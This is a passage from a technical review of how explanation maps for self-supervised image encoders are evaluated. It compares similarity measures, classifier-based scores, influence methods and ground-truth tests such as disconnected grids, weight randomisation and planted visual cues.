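A stretch changes directions as well as lengths, as the example shows, so it would matter even if length meant nothing. Using the identity matrix for $G$ is also a setting, though one that nobody has tuned. And length does seem to carry information. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) reports that a nearest-neighbour classifier is more accurate on images with longer embeddings, and that people agree more about the labels of such images. If hiding the bird shortened (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5), the cosine would still be 1 and RELAX would show no change, but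 the score of a classifier that adds the two components would fall by half.

A better defence is that the scale training settles on is useful, whatever determines it. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that measures of similarity should ignore rotations and uniform scaling but not every invertible linear map. They show that networks trained from different random starting points have similar main directions of variation, and cite work in which plain distances between representations were useful for other tasks. They also note that gradient descent is sensitive to scale and learns first along the directions with the most variance. Aubret and colleagues' 92.9% is further evidence that similarities in an encoder's raw coordinates are far from random.

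This is good reason to expect a large fall in similarity to mean something, but it is weaker support for ranking two regions of one photograph. Similarities can sort objects into categories well on average even if modestly stretching the representation space would reverse the ranking of the bird and the leaves.

### Matching the measure to the use

When an application itself compares representations by cosine similarity, the scale of each axis is no longer arbitrary. For example, stretching an axis would change the results of an image search engine that ranks photographs by the cosine similarity of their representations. The same is true of a program that flags images as duplicates when their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. An explanation of such an application should therefore use the exact vectors it compares, after any rescaling it applies.

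Even then, similarity to the photograph's own representation is often the wrong thing to explain. A user of image search wants to know why the engine returned a particular picture $y$, so the quantity to explain is $\cos(f(x), f(y))$, or the difference between two such values if the user wants to know why one result ranked above another. Hiding the leaves might lower the photograph's similarity to the original from 1 to 0.9 without changing the search results.

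Cosine similarity is much harder to justify if the application trains a linear classifier on the representation, because the classifier can adjust its weights to any scale. Some evaluations remove the scale on purpose. For example, *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) uses a linear probe that first shifts and rescales every component to mean zero and unit variance. Such a probe would not distinguish the three versions of the example, although their cosine similarities rank the regions in three different orders.

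Many classifiers fall between these cases. Training often penalises large weights, and a stretched axis needs smaller weights to have the same effect, so a classifier trained this way will rely more on that axis. How much the scale matters then depends on the penalty. If nobody knows how the representation will be used, a single similarity score cannot summarise its information content.

### Alternative distances

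One alternative is to rescale the space by the spread of the data. The whitened distance, also known as the Mahalanobis distance, divides by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of representations over a set of reference images. For a change $d = h - \tilde{h}$ it is

$$\sqrt{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d}$$

A linear map $D$ turns $d$ into $Dd$ and $\Sigma$ into $D\Sigma D^\top$, and the two effects cancel, so the distance is the same in all coordinates. The distance is the largest change that hiding the region can cause in any linear readout (a weighted sum of the components) whose values have a variance of one over the reference images.

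Perhaps nobody would use that readout. In Cain's digits network, the variance along different directions ranged from 0.015 to 36.6. After whitening, a change along the narrowest direction counts as much as one 49 times as large along the widest, even if the narrowest contains mostly noise. Masking may well shift representations along directions in which ordinary photographs hardly vary, and whitening would then exaggerate the damage.

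The reference set also has to be large. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a similarity measure unaffected by any invertible linear map cannot distinguish between representations that have at least as many components as there are images. The same problem affects distances between images. With 2,048 components and the 1,000 images of a typical RELAX test, whitening would put every pair of reference images at the same distance. Damping the directions with little variance avoids this but makes the result depend on the choice of coordinates again.

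A second approach is to count how many of an image's nearest neighbours change when a region is removed. The result is easy to understand because one can look at the pictures that entered and left the list. But finding neighbours requires a distance, and Cain's experiments show that the lists change with the coordinates, so this approach only suits applications that search by the same distance. The evaluator also has to choose the collection and the number of neighbours. A tiny change in the representation can replace the whole list if the collection is full of near-duplicates, while a large change may leave the list intact if the collection is sparse.

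The third alternative measures the change in many linear readouts at once. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, developed the mathematics for comparing two networks, and it carries over to one encoder before and after masking. Choose random target values for $M$ reference images, fit a readout $w$ to them, and record how much its output changes when a region disappears. Averaged over uncorrelated targets of unit variance, the squared change is

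$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top d)^2\big] = \frac{1}{M}\, d^\top P^{-1} \Sigma\, P^{-1} d, \qquad P = a\Sigma + bI$$

where $a$ sets the penalty on large outputs and $b$ the penalty on large weights. With $b = 0$, this is the squared whitened distance divided by $M$. With $a = 0$, directions in which the reference images vary most count most, even more than in Euclidean distance. With $a = 1$ and $b > 0$, the fit is ordinary ridge regression, and the directions that count most are those with a variance close to $b$.

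Suppose both components in the worked example have a variance of 1 before the stretch. The whitened distance then gives A and B equal scores in all three sets of coordinates. Ridge regression with $b = 1$ also gives them equal scores in the original coordinates, but after the stretch by 3 it gives B about three times the score of A (0.81 against 0.25, leaving out the factor $1/M$). With a penalty on the weights alone, the ratio is 81 to 1. Harvey and colleagues show that well-known measures for comparing networks differ in just this penalty, so the choice of measure determines which readouts are penalized least.

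Random targets treat every possible labelling of the reference images as equally relevant, including labellings no one would want. An evaluator can use real tasks instead, but these require labels, and the evaluation then ignores whatever the tasks don't use. Linear readouts also represent only applications that keep the encoder frozen. Kaiming He and colleagues found that accuracy with a linear probe was largely uncorrelated with accuracy after fine-tuning, which retrains the encoder as well. A region that matters little to any linear readout may therefore still matter to a fine-tuned model, though that model's encoder is no longer the one the map explained.

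## Scoring explanations through labels and downstream classifiers

A fall in the probability of "bird" from 0.9 to 0.3 is much easier to interpret than a fall in cosine similarity from 1 to 0.9, which may or may not matter to the people who use a representation. Researchers therefore often add a classifier and record how a class probability changes when they remove parts of the image. Probabilities also avoid the problem of scale, and researchers can use many existing tests for classifiers.

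The disadvantage is that the score depends on the classifier and its labels as well as the encoder. The map may even explain one network while the probability comes from another.

| Study | What the map explains | Where the probability comes from |
|---|---|---|
| RELAX | Three ResNet-50 encoders | AlexNet, a separate classifier |
| NEM-U | The last embedding layer of a ResNet-50 classifier | The output of the same classifier |
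| COCOA | SimCLR and SimSiam encoders, and an X-ray classifier | A linear probe on the same encoder, or the X-ray classifier's own last layer |

### Monotonicity with a separate classifier

Wickstrøm and colleagues measure faithfulness by monotonicity, which they take from earlier work by Nguyen and Martínez. If a pixel matters to a classifier, the class probability should become more uncertain when the pixel's value is unknown. Let $a_i$ be the score that the map gives to pixel $i$, and $u_i$ the uncertainty in the probability when that pixel is unknown. One can estimate $u_i$ by trying many values for the pixel, or for a small group of pixels. Monotonicity is the rank correlation between the two over the whole image:

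$$\text{monotonicity} = \text{corr}\big(|a_i|,\, u_i\big)$$

It is 1 if the map ranks the pixels in the same order as the classifier's uncertainty does, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

Suppose the photograph of the two birds has only four regions. A classifier's uncertainty is greatest when the large bird is unknown, followed by the small bird, the leaves and the sky. A map that ranks the regions as large bird, leaves, small bird, sky has two neighbours in the wrong order, so its monotonicity is 0.8.

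The test of RELAX used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three runs. The table gives the scores as printed, which are apparently correlations multiplied by 100.

| Method | Trained with labels | SimCLR | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 12.8 | 14.8 | 14.6 |
| Smoothed saliency | 15.4 | 14.3 | 14.0 |
| Guided saliency | 15.3 | 15.3 | 14.2 |
| RELAX | 18.3 | 20.2 | 21.3 |
| U-RELAX | 23.6 | 22.9 | 18.3 |

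RELAX scores 5 to 7 points higher than plain saliency for every encoder. U-RELAX scores a few points higher than RELAX for two encoders but three points lower for SwAV. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest that removing uncertain pixels lets the classifier focus on a few highly relevant features, but this does not explain the loss for SwAV. They also chose U-RELAX's threshold partly by its monotonicity, which may have favoured it.

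The maps explain ResNet-50 encoders, but the uncertainties come from AlexNet, an older network with a different design that was trained with labels. AlexNet never receives the representation that the map is supposed to explain. Suppose SimCLR relies mostly on the leaves, then on the large bird, the sky and the small bird, in that order. A map with this ranking would be perfectly faithful to SimCLR, but its monotonicity would be 0 if AlexNet had the uncertainties in the example above. A less faithful map that put the birds first would score higher.

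Networks do seem to differ this much. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared the attribution maps of four encoders of handwritten digits, three trained without labels on different tasks and one from a classifier. For each pair of encoders, the average correlation between their maps was only 0.31 to 0.44. Those networks were small and the images were simple, but the SEAMS masks for two ImageNet classifiers also shared fewer than 15% of their pixels.

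RELAX's lead over saliency therefore suggests that its maps cover content useful for image classification, but it is weak evidence that SimCLR or SwAV uses that content. A map computed from AlexNet alone would probably beat every method in the table, even though it would contain no information about the encoders.

Comparing the encoders is even less reliable. The encoder trained with labels performs best with U-RELAX, but it has the lowest monotonicity of the three with RELAX and with plain saliency, although Wickstrøm and colleagues say it performs best overall. As with localisation scores, differences along a row reflect both the quality of the maps and properties of the encoders, in this case their resemblance to AlexNet.

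### Using a map of the representation to explain the class

Møller and colleagues avoid this mismatch by using a single network, a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet. They make maps for its last embedding layer and treat these maps as if they explained the class output. They train NEM-U's mask network on 10,000 images from ImageNet's validation set and test all the methods on another 1,000.

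| Method | Monotonicity |
|---|---|
| NEM-U | 0.568 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.512 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.505 |
| RELAX | 0.463 |
| U-RELAX | 0.441 |
| Saliency | 0.400 |

The three gradient methods explain the label-free target here, so none of the maps use the class label. One of these methods, Gradient SHAP, averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

These correlations are much higher than those in the RELAX study, which used AlexNet. For an encoder trained with labels, RELAX scores 0.463 here, compared with about 0.18 in that study, and saliency scores 0.400, compared with about 0.13. Both studies used ImageNet photographs and the same software library, so the difference is consistent with the suspicion that AlexNet relies on different evidence. It is not proof, because the studies may have used different settings, such as the number of pixels altered at a time.

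NEM-U's first place is surprising because monotonicity compares rankings and NEM-U's masks are not meant to rank pixels. One possible reason is that the uncertainties fall roughly into two groups, high on the object and low elsewhere. A mask that separates these groups cleanly would get a high rank correlation even if it ordered the pixels within each group arbitrarily.

The test is sound for this network, but the network is not self-supervised. In a classifier, the output scores are a linear function of the representation, $z = Wh + b$, and training shapes $h$ to make those scores accurate. Much of what changes the representation will therefore also change the class. SimCLR is not trained to predict ImageNet's classes, so a map of its representation could be equally faithful but predict changes in a class probability much less well. The result supports these methods for encoders trained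 with labels, but it does not show how well they work on self-supervised models, for which most of them were designed.

### A probe on the same encoder

Lin and colleagues tested self-supervised encoders directly by attaching a linear probe to each one. They used SimCLR on ImageNet and SimSiam on CIFAR-10. SimSiam matches two views of an image without comparing them to other images. A third encoder came from a classifier that labels bone and joint X-rays as normal or abnormal, and the classifier's own last layer supplied the probabilities.

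They made maps with four explanation targets: similarity to the image's own representation, that similarity minus similarity to the foil, similarity to the corpus, and COCOA's full target, which uses both corpus and foil. They paired each target with Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and RISE, the random-mask procedure that RELAX is based on. Pairing RISE with the first target gives RELAX with a blurred fill.

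The test then deleted or inserted pixels in the order given by each map and recorded the probability of the corpus class, which is the class the classifier predicts for most corpus images. It covered 250 images from each photograph dataset and 50 X-rays, with five runs. For ImageNet, the corpora came from ten easily recognised classes. The table compares RELAX with COCOA when both use RISE. Higher is better for insertion and lower is better for deletion.

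| Encoder and image | Insertion, RELAX | Insertion, COCOA | Deletion, RELAX | Deletion, COCOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, image in the corpus class | 0.396 | 0.456 | 0.160 | 0.126 |
| SimSiam, image in the corpus class | 0.630 | 0.663 | 0.283 | 0.256 |
| X-rays, image in the corpus class | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.600 | 0.415 |
| SimCLR, image in another class | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
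| SimSiam, image in another class | 0.039 | 0.107 | 0.080 | 0.031 |
| X-rays, image in another class | 0.330 | 0.590 | 0.433 | 0.181 |

COCOA also leads in nearly all the comparisons with the other two attribution methods. One exception is insertion for SimSiam with Integrated Gradients on images of the corpus class, where COCOA scores 0.386 and the own-similarity target scores 0.403. COCOA still led when Lin and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with the inner product in all the targets. It also performed well with a corpus of one image, and corpora of 20 or more images gave similar results.

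For images in the corpus class, the gain for SimCLR comes from combining the corpus with the foil. With RISE, the insertion score is 0.396 for similarity to the image itself, 0.394 for similarity to the corpus, 0.424 for similarity to the image minus the foil, and 0.456 for the full target.

Lin and colleagues consider this test more interesting than scoring COCOA by its own target, because they did not design COCOA to track a classifier's probability. But COCOA's target is closely related to that probability, since it is a projection onto the difference between the corpus and foil means, which is already a simple linear classifier. COCOA also received 100 images chosen by class, while RELAX received no class information. We should therefore expect COCOA to have some advantage in a test based on class probabilities.

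The results for images in another class need even more careful interpretation. Suppose the photograph shows the two birds and the corpus consists of cats. RELAX gives the highest scores to the pixels that keep the photograph similar to itself. Inserting those pixels first makes the birds visible early and keeps the probability of "cat" low. RELAX's 0.039 for SimSiam is below the 0.070 for random scores, but its maps may still be correct, because they aren't meant to find pixels that resemble a cat. These rows show that COCOA can find such pixels. For SimCLR, all the probabilities in these rows are 0.001 or less, so the differences between them have little practical meaning.

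### Directions that a probe ignores

A classifier can miss changes in the representation even when it uses the right encoder. If hiding a region changes the representation by $d$, it changes the probe's scores by $Wd$. The probabilities depend only on the differences between these scores, so a probe with $K$ classes responds to at most $K - 1$ independent directions. A probe for CIFAR-10's ten classes therefore does not respond to changes along at least 503 of the 512 directions in SimSiam's representation. For a probe with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the same is true of at least 1,049 of the 2,048 directions in a ResNet-50 representation.

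Suppose a toy encoder represents the bird photograph as (2, 3), where the first component responds to birds and the second to foliage. Hiding the large bird gives (1, 3), and hiding the leaves gives (2, 0). If we measure change by Euclidean distance in these coordinates, hiding the leaves moves the representation three times as far, so a correct map of the whole representation should rank the leaves first. A probe for "bird" might compute $4h_1 - 6$ and convert the result to a probability with the logistic function. The probability is 0.88 for the intact photograph, 0.12 without the bird and still 0.88 without the leaves. The map therefore ranks an irrelevant region first when scored with this probe, but the same ranking would be correct under a probe for "forest" that used only the second component.

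A poor score with one probe can mean that the explanation map is wrong, or that it correctly highlights information that the encoder stores but the probe's labels do not need. Self-supervised encoders are useful largely because they keep information for many tasks, so the second possibility is hard to dismiss.

Probabilities can also obscure changes in directions that the probe does use. If the probe's score for "bird" is 10, the probability is above 0.9999. If hiding a region halves the score, the probability falls only to about 0.993. Recording the score avoids this problem, but the score depends on details of the probe's training that do not affect its predictions.

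### The loss that trains the probe

Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, kept encoders frozen and changed only the loss used to train the probe. Most probes learn with cross-entropy, which converts the scores of all classes into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(w_c^\top h)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k^\top h)}$$

Adding the same vector $\Delta w$ to the weights of every class shifts every score by $\Delta w^\top h$. This shift cancels in the softmax, so the probabilities and the loss stay the same. But attribution methods often explain the score $w_c^\top h$, and for most of them the shift adds a map of $\Delta w^\top h$ to the original map. Since $\Delta w$ is arbitrary, so is the added map.

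Gairola and colleagues built two probes of this kind that make identical predictions for every input. They placed photographs of different classes in a grid, explained one class with layer-wise relevance propagation, and measured the share of positive relevance that fell on the photograph of that class. The share was 65.7% for one probe and 11.9% for the other.

Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so a probe trained with it is penalised for the wrong classes if it raises all its scores together. The next table gives the percentage of relevance on the correct photograph for four ResNet-50 encoders, again calculated with layer-wise relevance propagation. BYOL, DINO and MoCo-v2 are self-supervised.

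| Encoder | Probe trained with cross-entropy | Probe trained with binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52 | 92 |
| MoCo-v2 | 50 | 80 |
| BYOL | 48 | 66 |
| CLIP | 19 | 51 |

With cross-entropy, the three self-supervised encoders scored within 4 points of each other, while changing the loss added 18 to 40 points. The effect depends on the attribution method and the architecture. On standard ResNets, two gradient-based methods, Grad-CAM and input times gradient, showed no consistent improvement. On a DINO vision transformer, three other methods improved by 4.8 to 11.7 points, while the probe's accuracy hardly changed (77.2% against 77.6%).

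The form of the probe also affects the scores. Replacing the linear probe with a three-layer network built to be easy to explain raised the score for DINO with Integrated Gradients from 70 to 89. Ordinary multi-layer probes lowered the grid scores on ImageNet.

Gairola and colleagues describe the maps from probes trained with binary cross-entropy as better explanations. These maps are certainly more specific to the class, which helps someone who wants to know why a classifier chose it. But the attribution method and the encoder were the same in both columns. The maps differ because the probe's score changed, and each may be equally faithful to the score it explains.

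For probes trained with cross-entropy, we can remove the arbitrary shift by explaining $w_c - \bar{w}$, where $\bar{w}$ is the mean of the weights over all classes. Any two probes that differ only by $\Delta w$ then give the same result. The shift does not affect COCOA's deletion and insertion curves because they use probabilities.

The probe can also affect comparisons between encoders. In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary classifiers with contrastive networks, which use labels to learn to place images of the same class close together. They report that explanations of the contrastive networks are more faithful. However, the last layer of the ordinary classifiers was trained with the rest of the network, while the contrastive networks had a linear classifier trained afterwards. Given how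 much a probe's training can change the maps, some of the reported difference may come from that last layer.

### Explaining a representation by training examples

Labels play a similar role in testing explanations that score training examples instead of pixels. For the bird photograph, such an explanation might list the ten training images that most influenced its representation.

Crabbé and van der Schaar adapted two families of these methods to encoders. Loss-based methods estimate how the loss $L$ on a test image $x$ would change if a training image $x^n$ were missing. One version, the influence function, does so without retraining:

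$$\delta^n L \approx \frac{1}{N}\big\langle \nabla_\theta L(x),\; H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x^n) \big\rangle$$

Here $N$ is the number of training images and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. The adapted version takes gradients only with respect to the encoder's weights $\theta$, because users discard the rest of the network. It has no obvious extension to SimCLR, whose loss compares several images at once. Representation-based methods search for training images with representations similar to the test image's, or for a mixture of training images whose average representation is close to it.

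To test both families, they scored 1,000 training examples for each of 1,000 test examples and checked how many of the top-ranked training examples had the same label as the test example. Top-ranked examples shared the label substantially more often than the lowest-ranked ones, and representation-based methods usually did better than loss-based ones.

Scores on this test depend on the encoder as much as on the explanation method. If an encoder groups photographs by background, the correct neighbours of the bird photograph are pictures of leaves, and a correct explanation scores badly. A program that ignored the encoder and picked training images by their labels would get a perfect score. Crabbé and van der Schaar partly acknowledge the dependence on the encoder, remarking that the result also validates their encoders because these were trained without labels.

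The correct list may vary a lot between encoders. In their own comparison of four encoders of handwritten digits, the importance scores that two encoders gave to the same training examples had a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.12. But label agreement is computed from the same classes for all four encoders.

Loss-based methods are also harder to score with labels, because an influential training example need not resemble the test image. A training image of a bat might affect the representation of a bird by teaching the encoder to keep the two apart. A score based on shared labels would count the bat image as a mistake.

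### KREPES

Zarvandi, Timothy and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation*, test influence in several ways. Their method, KREPES, first replaces the trained network with a simpler model based on its neural tangent kernel. This kernel, $k$, treats two inputs as similar if small changes to the network's weights would affect its outputs for both in similar ways. The representation of a test input then becomes a weighted sum over selected training examples, called landmarks. KREPES calculates how far one step of optimisation on the self-supervised loss would move each landmark's weights $A_l$, starting from a solution that reflects only the structure of the data. The influence of landmark $x_l$ on the test input $x_t$ is

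$$k(x_l, x_t)\,\lVert \Delta A_l \rVert$$

A negative value means that the landmark pushes the representation away.

One of their tests again uses label agreement, but with a better baseline, the nearest landmarks by cosine similarity in the encoder's representation space. On Adult, a dataset of census records labelled by income, the top landmark has the same label as the test record in 87.2% of cases, compared with 80.9% for the nearest landmark. On Covertype, a dataset of forest types, the figures are 77.2% and 55.0%.

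Zarvandi and colleagues take this as evidence that KREPES finds what drives the representation instead of just retrieving nearby points. But the nearest neighbours are, by definition, the examples that the representation places closest. If KREPES agrees with the labels more often than those neighbours do, its kernel may separate the classes better than the representation does.

A second test classifies inputs by the labels of their 50 nearest neighbours in the original network's representation space, then removes the ten most influential landmark examples and measures the fall in confidence. For SimCLR on ImageNet, confidence falls by 0.0453, compared with 0.0002 after removing ten random landmarks. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding falls are 0.0780 and 0.0010.

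The gap is large but easy to produce, because random landmarks are rarely among an input's 50 nearest neighbours and removing them hardly ever changes the vote. Removing the ten nearest neighbours would be a much stronger baseline. If all 50 votes count equally, a fall of 0.0453 is a little over two votes, which might happen whenever ten close neighbours are replaced by ten more distant ones.

Because the encoder also stays frozen in this test, deleting an example from the list of neighbours shows how the vote depends on it, but not whether training on it shaped the encoder. A direct test of influence would remove the top-ranked examples from the training data, train the encoder again and measure how far the test representation moved. The control would remove an equal number of similar examples with low influence scores. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and representations from separate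 runs would need to be aligned before comparison, but a small encoder would be enough to check the method.

KREPES explains a simplified model, so Zarvandi and colleagues also compare that model with the original network. In the reported results, the two models' downstream accuracies differ by at most 1.1 percentage points. For SimCLR on ImageNet, the Kendall rank correlation between their class probabilities is 0.797, so they put about 90% of pairs in the same order. The simplified model therefore predicts classes much as the network does, but it could still depend on different training examples.

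A final measure is the number of most influential landmarks needed to include every CIFAR-10 class. It is 12 for the training loss with the highest accuracy (91.18%), 27 for SimCLR (90.36%) and 81 for the loss with the lowest accuracy (89.75%). Zarvandi and colleagues interpret low numbers as a sign that the landmarks reflect the classes. Drawing at random from ten equally common classes would take about 29 landmarks on average to include them all, so SimCLR's 27 is close to chance. Like label agreement, this measure is better evidence of how an encoder relates to the classes than of whether the influence scores are right.

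### When to use a classifier

Classifier-based tests work best when the encoder will be used for the same classification task. Suppose a hospital plans to use a self-supervised encoder with a linear classifier to flag abnormal X-rays. Directions that this classifier ignores cannot affect its decisions, so it doesn't matter that the test ignores them too.

The test should then use the hospital's own classifier, trained with the loss it will use in practice, and the map should explain the probability of "abnormal" that the encoder and classifier together produce. If the hospital has not yet trained a classifier, COCOA is a reasonable substitute, with abnormal X-rays as the corpus and normal ones as the foil. A map of the whole representation is less suitable because it may correctly highlight the patient's position or the type of scanner, neither of which needs to affect the diagnosis.

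If the encoder will serve several known tasks, an evaluator can run the test with a probe for each task and report the results separately. An average could hide that a method works for recognising objects but fails for recognising scenes.

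## Tests in which the right answer is known

Researchers can make up for the lack of ground truth by building a case in which they control what can influence the output, then checking whether an attribution method identifies that influence. They can disconnect part of the image from the output, erase what the network has learned, train the network to rely on a cue they chose, or generate the image from known factors.

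### Grids with disconnected cells

The simplest test uses a grid of photographs of different classes, like the one Gairola and colleagues used to compare probes. Four photographs that a classifier recognises with at least 99% confidence form a 2 by 2 grid. An attribution map with the same score everywhere puts 0.25 of its positive relevance on the correct cell.

The right answer is still uncertain in this version, because the classifier processes the whole grid. If two cells show dogs of different breeds, fur in one cell can raise the score for the breed in the other, so a map that marks both dogs may be right.

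*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) introduced a setup called DiFull, which runs each of the four cells through the convolutional layers separately and gives each cell its own classification head. Each head receives features only from its own cell, so the other three cells cannot affect its class score. Painting those cells black would not guarantee this, because a network can respond to the shape and position of a black square. Two of the cells show the same class, so a method that highlights everything typical of that class will mark both, although only one can influence the score.

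In a later, longer study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) computed 2,000 maps per method on two large convolutional classifiers. Integrated Gradients and other gradient methods were almost perfect because the derivative of the class score with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. Occlusion, which slides a patch over the image and records how the score changes, also did well.

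Grad-CAM failed because it averages the gradient of each feature channel over all positions and uses that average as the channel's weight everywhere. If a channel that responds to wings matters in the top-left cell, Grad-CAM also highlights wings in the bottom-right cell. Layer-CAM, a variant that skips the averaging, does not have this problem.

RISE, the random-mask procedure behind RELAX, did poorly throughout. Rao and colleagues explain that a disconnected pixel gets credit whenever it shares a mask with pixels that matter.

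However, passing DiFull proves little about gradient methods. On ordinary grids, the same methods spread their positive scores almost evenly over all four cells when they were used to score input pixels. Rao and colleagues call a good DiFull score necessary but not sufficient, because the test does not measure how a map distributes importance inside the correct cell.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, the family to which HiLRP belongs, also passed, but its result depends on how the network is implemented. It lacks implementation invariance, the property that two models computing the same function get the same attributions (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). Rao and colleagues show that rewriting a network without changing its outputs can give high scores to pixels with no influence.

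### A grid for encoders

DiFull needs separate heads but not classes, so it carries over to an encoder easily. Let $x_1, \dots, x_4$ be the cells of a grid $X$. Run the encoder on each cell separately, scale each representation to length one, multiply it by a weight $w_i$ that the experimenter chooses, and join the four results into one long vector $F(X)$. For an altered grid $\tilde{X}$, the cosine similarity is then

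$$\cos\big(F(X), F(\tilde{X})\big) = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2 \cos\big(f(x_i), f(\tilde{x}_i)\big)}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0, only the first cell can influence the result, as in DiFull. A second copy of the first cell's photograph, placed in a cell with weight 0, corresponds to DiFull's repeated class. A method that marks any content resembling the representation will mark both copies.

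The weights also allow a stricter test than DiFull's, because they need not be zero. Suppose the photograph of the two birds fills two cells, with weights of 1 and 1/2. The first copy then contributes four times as much to the similarity as the second, and a method such as Integrated Gradients should give it four times the total score. This tests the size of the scores as well as whether they are zero, but only for whole cells.

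RELAX's scores need a correction before this test. A disconnected pixel's mask value is independent of the similarity, so its expected score is the mean mask value times the mean similarity. If half the image is visible on average and the mean similarity is 0.6, that score is 0.30. Suppose the pixels in the correct cell score 0.33. RELAX has then ranked the pixels correctly, but only 0.33/1.23, or 27%, of its total score lies in the correct cell, barely more than the 25% expected by chance. Subtracting 0.30 from every pixel's score raises the share to 100%, apart from sampling noise and a blurred band at the cell's border. The same offset may explain part of RISE's poor result.

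Since each cell passes through the encoder separately, the test works for encoders of any size and design, including transformers, which Rao and colleagues did not test. But the separate passes also remove much of what makes large transformers hard to explain. When a transformer processes a whole natural photograph, every patch can exchange information with every other patch, and no region is fully cut off from the output. A method that correctly assigns no importance to regions that are cut off may still go wrong where a region's influence is weak.

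### Randomising the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different check, which replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and computes the map again. If the map barely changes, it cannot depend much on what the network learned. An edge detector fails this test because it never uses the network, even though its maps can look convincing.

SEAMS masks sometimes resemble edge maps, so Trędowicz and colleagues ran the check on 100 ImageNet photographs with every weight in the network randomised. The next table shows the result alongside their comparisons between trained networks. Overlap is the number of pixels selected by both masks divided by the number selected by either.

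| Masks compared | Pearson correlation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same trained network, different random starts of the optimisation | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.52 to 0.62 |
| Two trained networks of different designs | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.13 |
| A trained network and its randomised version | 0.28 | 0.04 |

The correlation of 0.28 is far below the 0.83 or more between repeated runs, so the masks clearly depend on the learned weights. The overlap is about chance level, since two unrelated masks that each cover 8% of an image have an overlap of 0.08/1.92, or 0.04.

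The middle row makes the correlation harder to interpret. A random network has learned nothing, so any similarity between its masks and the trained network's must come from the image, the architecture or the SEAMS procedure. The masks of two trained networks correlate barely more than those of a trained and a random network. Much of their similarity may therefore have the same sources, although their higher overlap suggests that the trained networks also share some learned evidence.

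Trędowicz and colleagues describe the check as a positive control, meaning that it shows their procedure can detect a total loss of learned structure. This limit on the claim is sensible, because a program that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would also produce unrelated maps before and after randomisation. Its correlation would be about zero, better than SEAMS's 0.28, even though its maps would be worthless. The check can expose a method that ignores the network, but ranking methods by how much their maps change favours those that produce noise.

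A faithful method should not give zero similarity between its maps of a trained network and a network with random weights. The random network still computes something, and its output usually responds more to sharp edges than to blank sky, so faithful maps of both networks should give some weight to the edges. Nobody knows how similar the two maps should be, so the test has a right answer only for methods that ignore the weights completely.

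Randomisation can reduce the overlap between maps regardless of the method's quality. If a random encoder gives nearly the same representation to every image, SEAMS can preserve that representation with almost no visible pixels, and the penalty on mask size will shrink the mask to nearly nothing. Reporting mask sizes before and after randomisation would reveal this.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning*, Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis (2022) randomised a network one layer at a time, starting at the output. After a certain layer their maps became zero everywhere, which they count as passing the test. This does show that the maps depend on the weights, but the cause may be that the similarity no longer changes with the image, in which case almost any method would have passed.

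Randomising from the output downwards has a further weakness when the explanation target is a similarity. In a classifier, randomising the last layer means that the "bird" output no longer corresponds to birds. But a random linear layer with many outputs roughly preserves the angles between its inputs. If an encoder or its projection head ends in a linear layer, randomising that layer makes the target approximately equal to the similarity one layer below, which still reflects everything the lower layers learned. A faithful map might then change very little and so fail the test.

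### Planting a shortcut

Weight randomisation removes everything a network has learned. Another test is to train the network to rely on a known cue, then check whether the map highlights that cue. This is easy to set up for a classifier. For example, one can add a small red square to every training photograph of a bird, then confirm that the network relies on the square by checking that adding it to a photograph of a car changes the answer to "bird".

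Self-supervised training uses no class labels, so the square cannot be tied to a class. Putting the same square on every photograph would not help SimCLR tell one photograph from another. The mark has to be the same in both views of a photograph but differ between photographs. The experimenter could randomly choose one of 1,024 small patterns for each photograph and paste it into both views after cropping and colour distortion, so that neither alters it. The pattern's position should vary between views, because otherwise the map could be right by always highlighting the same corner.

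SimCLR's loss strongly rewards using such a mark. A batch of 8,192 photographs has 16,384 views, or about 16 for each pattern. An encoder that recognised only the pattern would leave each view with 15 candidates for its partner, for a loss of about $\log 15$, or 2.7, compared with $\log 16{,}383$, or 9.7, for an encoder that could not distinguish any views. Ten bits of information in a tiny square can therefore remove most of the loss. The suspected colour shortcut in SimCLR suggests that encoders learn to use such cues in real training.

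Still, the experimenter must verify the reliance before judging any map. Write $A_a$ for photograph $A$ with pattern $a$. The comparison

$$\cos\big(f(A_b), f(B_b)\big) \quad \text{against} \quad \cos\big(f(A_b), f(A_a)\big)$$

needs no labels. The images in the first pair share only the pattern, and those in the second pair share only the photograph. If the first similarity is higher, the pattern outweighs the photograph, at least in the coordinates that the encoder happens to use. In the extreme case, $f(A_b)$ and $f(B_b)$ are the same vector whatever the photographs show. The conclusion then holds in any coordinates, and a correct map should place nearly all its importance on the mark.

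The experimenter should run this check on the vector that the map explains. A low training loss shows that the whole network, including the projection head, uses the pattern, but the encoder's output may still contain plenty of information about the rest of the photograph. A linear probe can measure how much information the output contains about which pattern is present. The patterns serve as the labels, so no annotation is needed.

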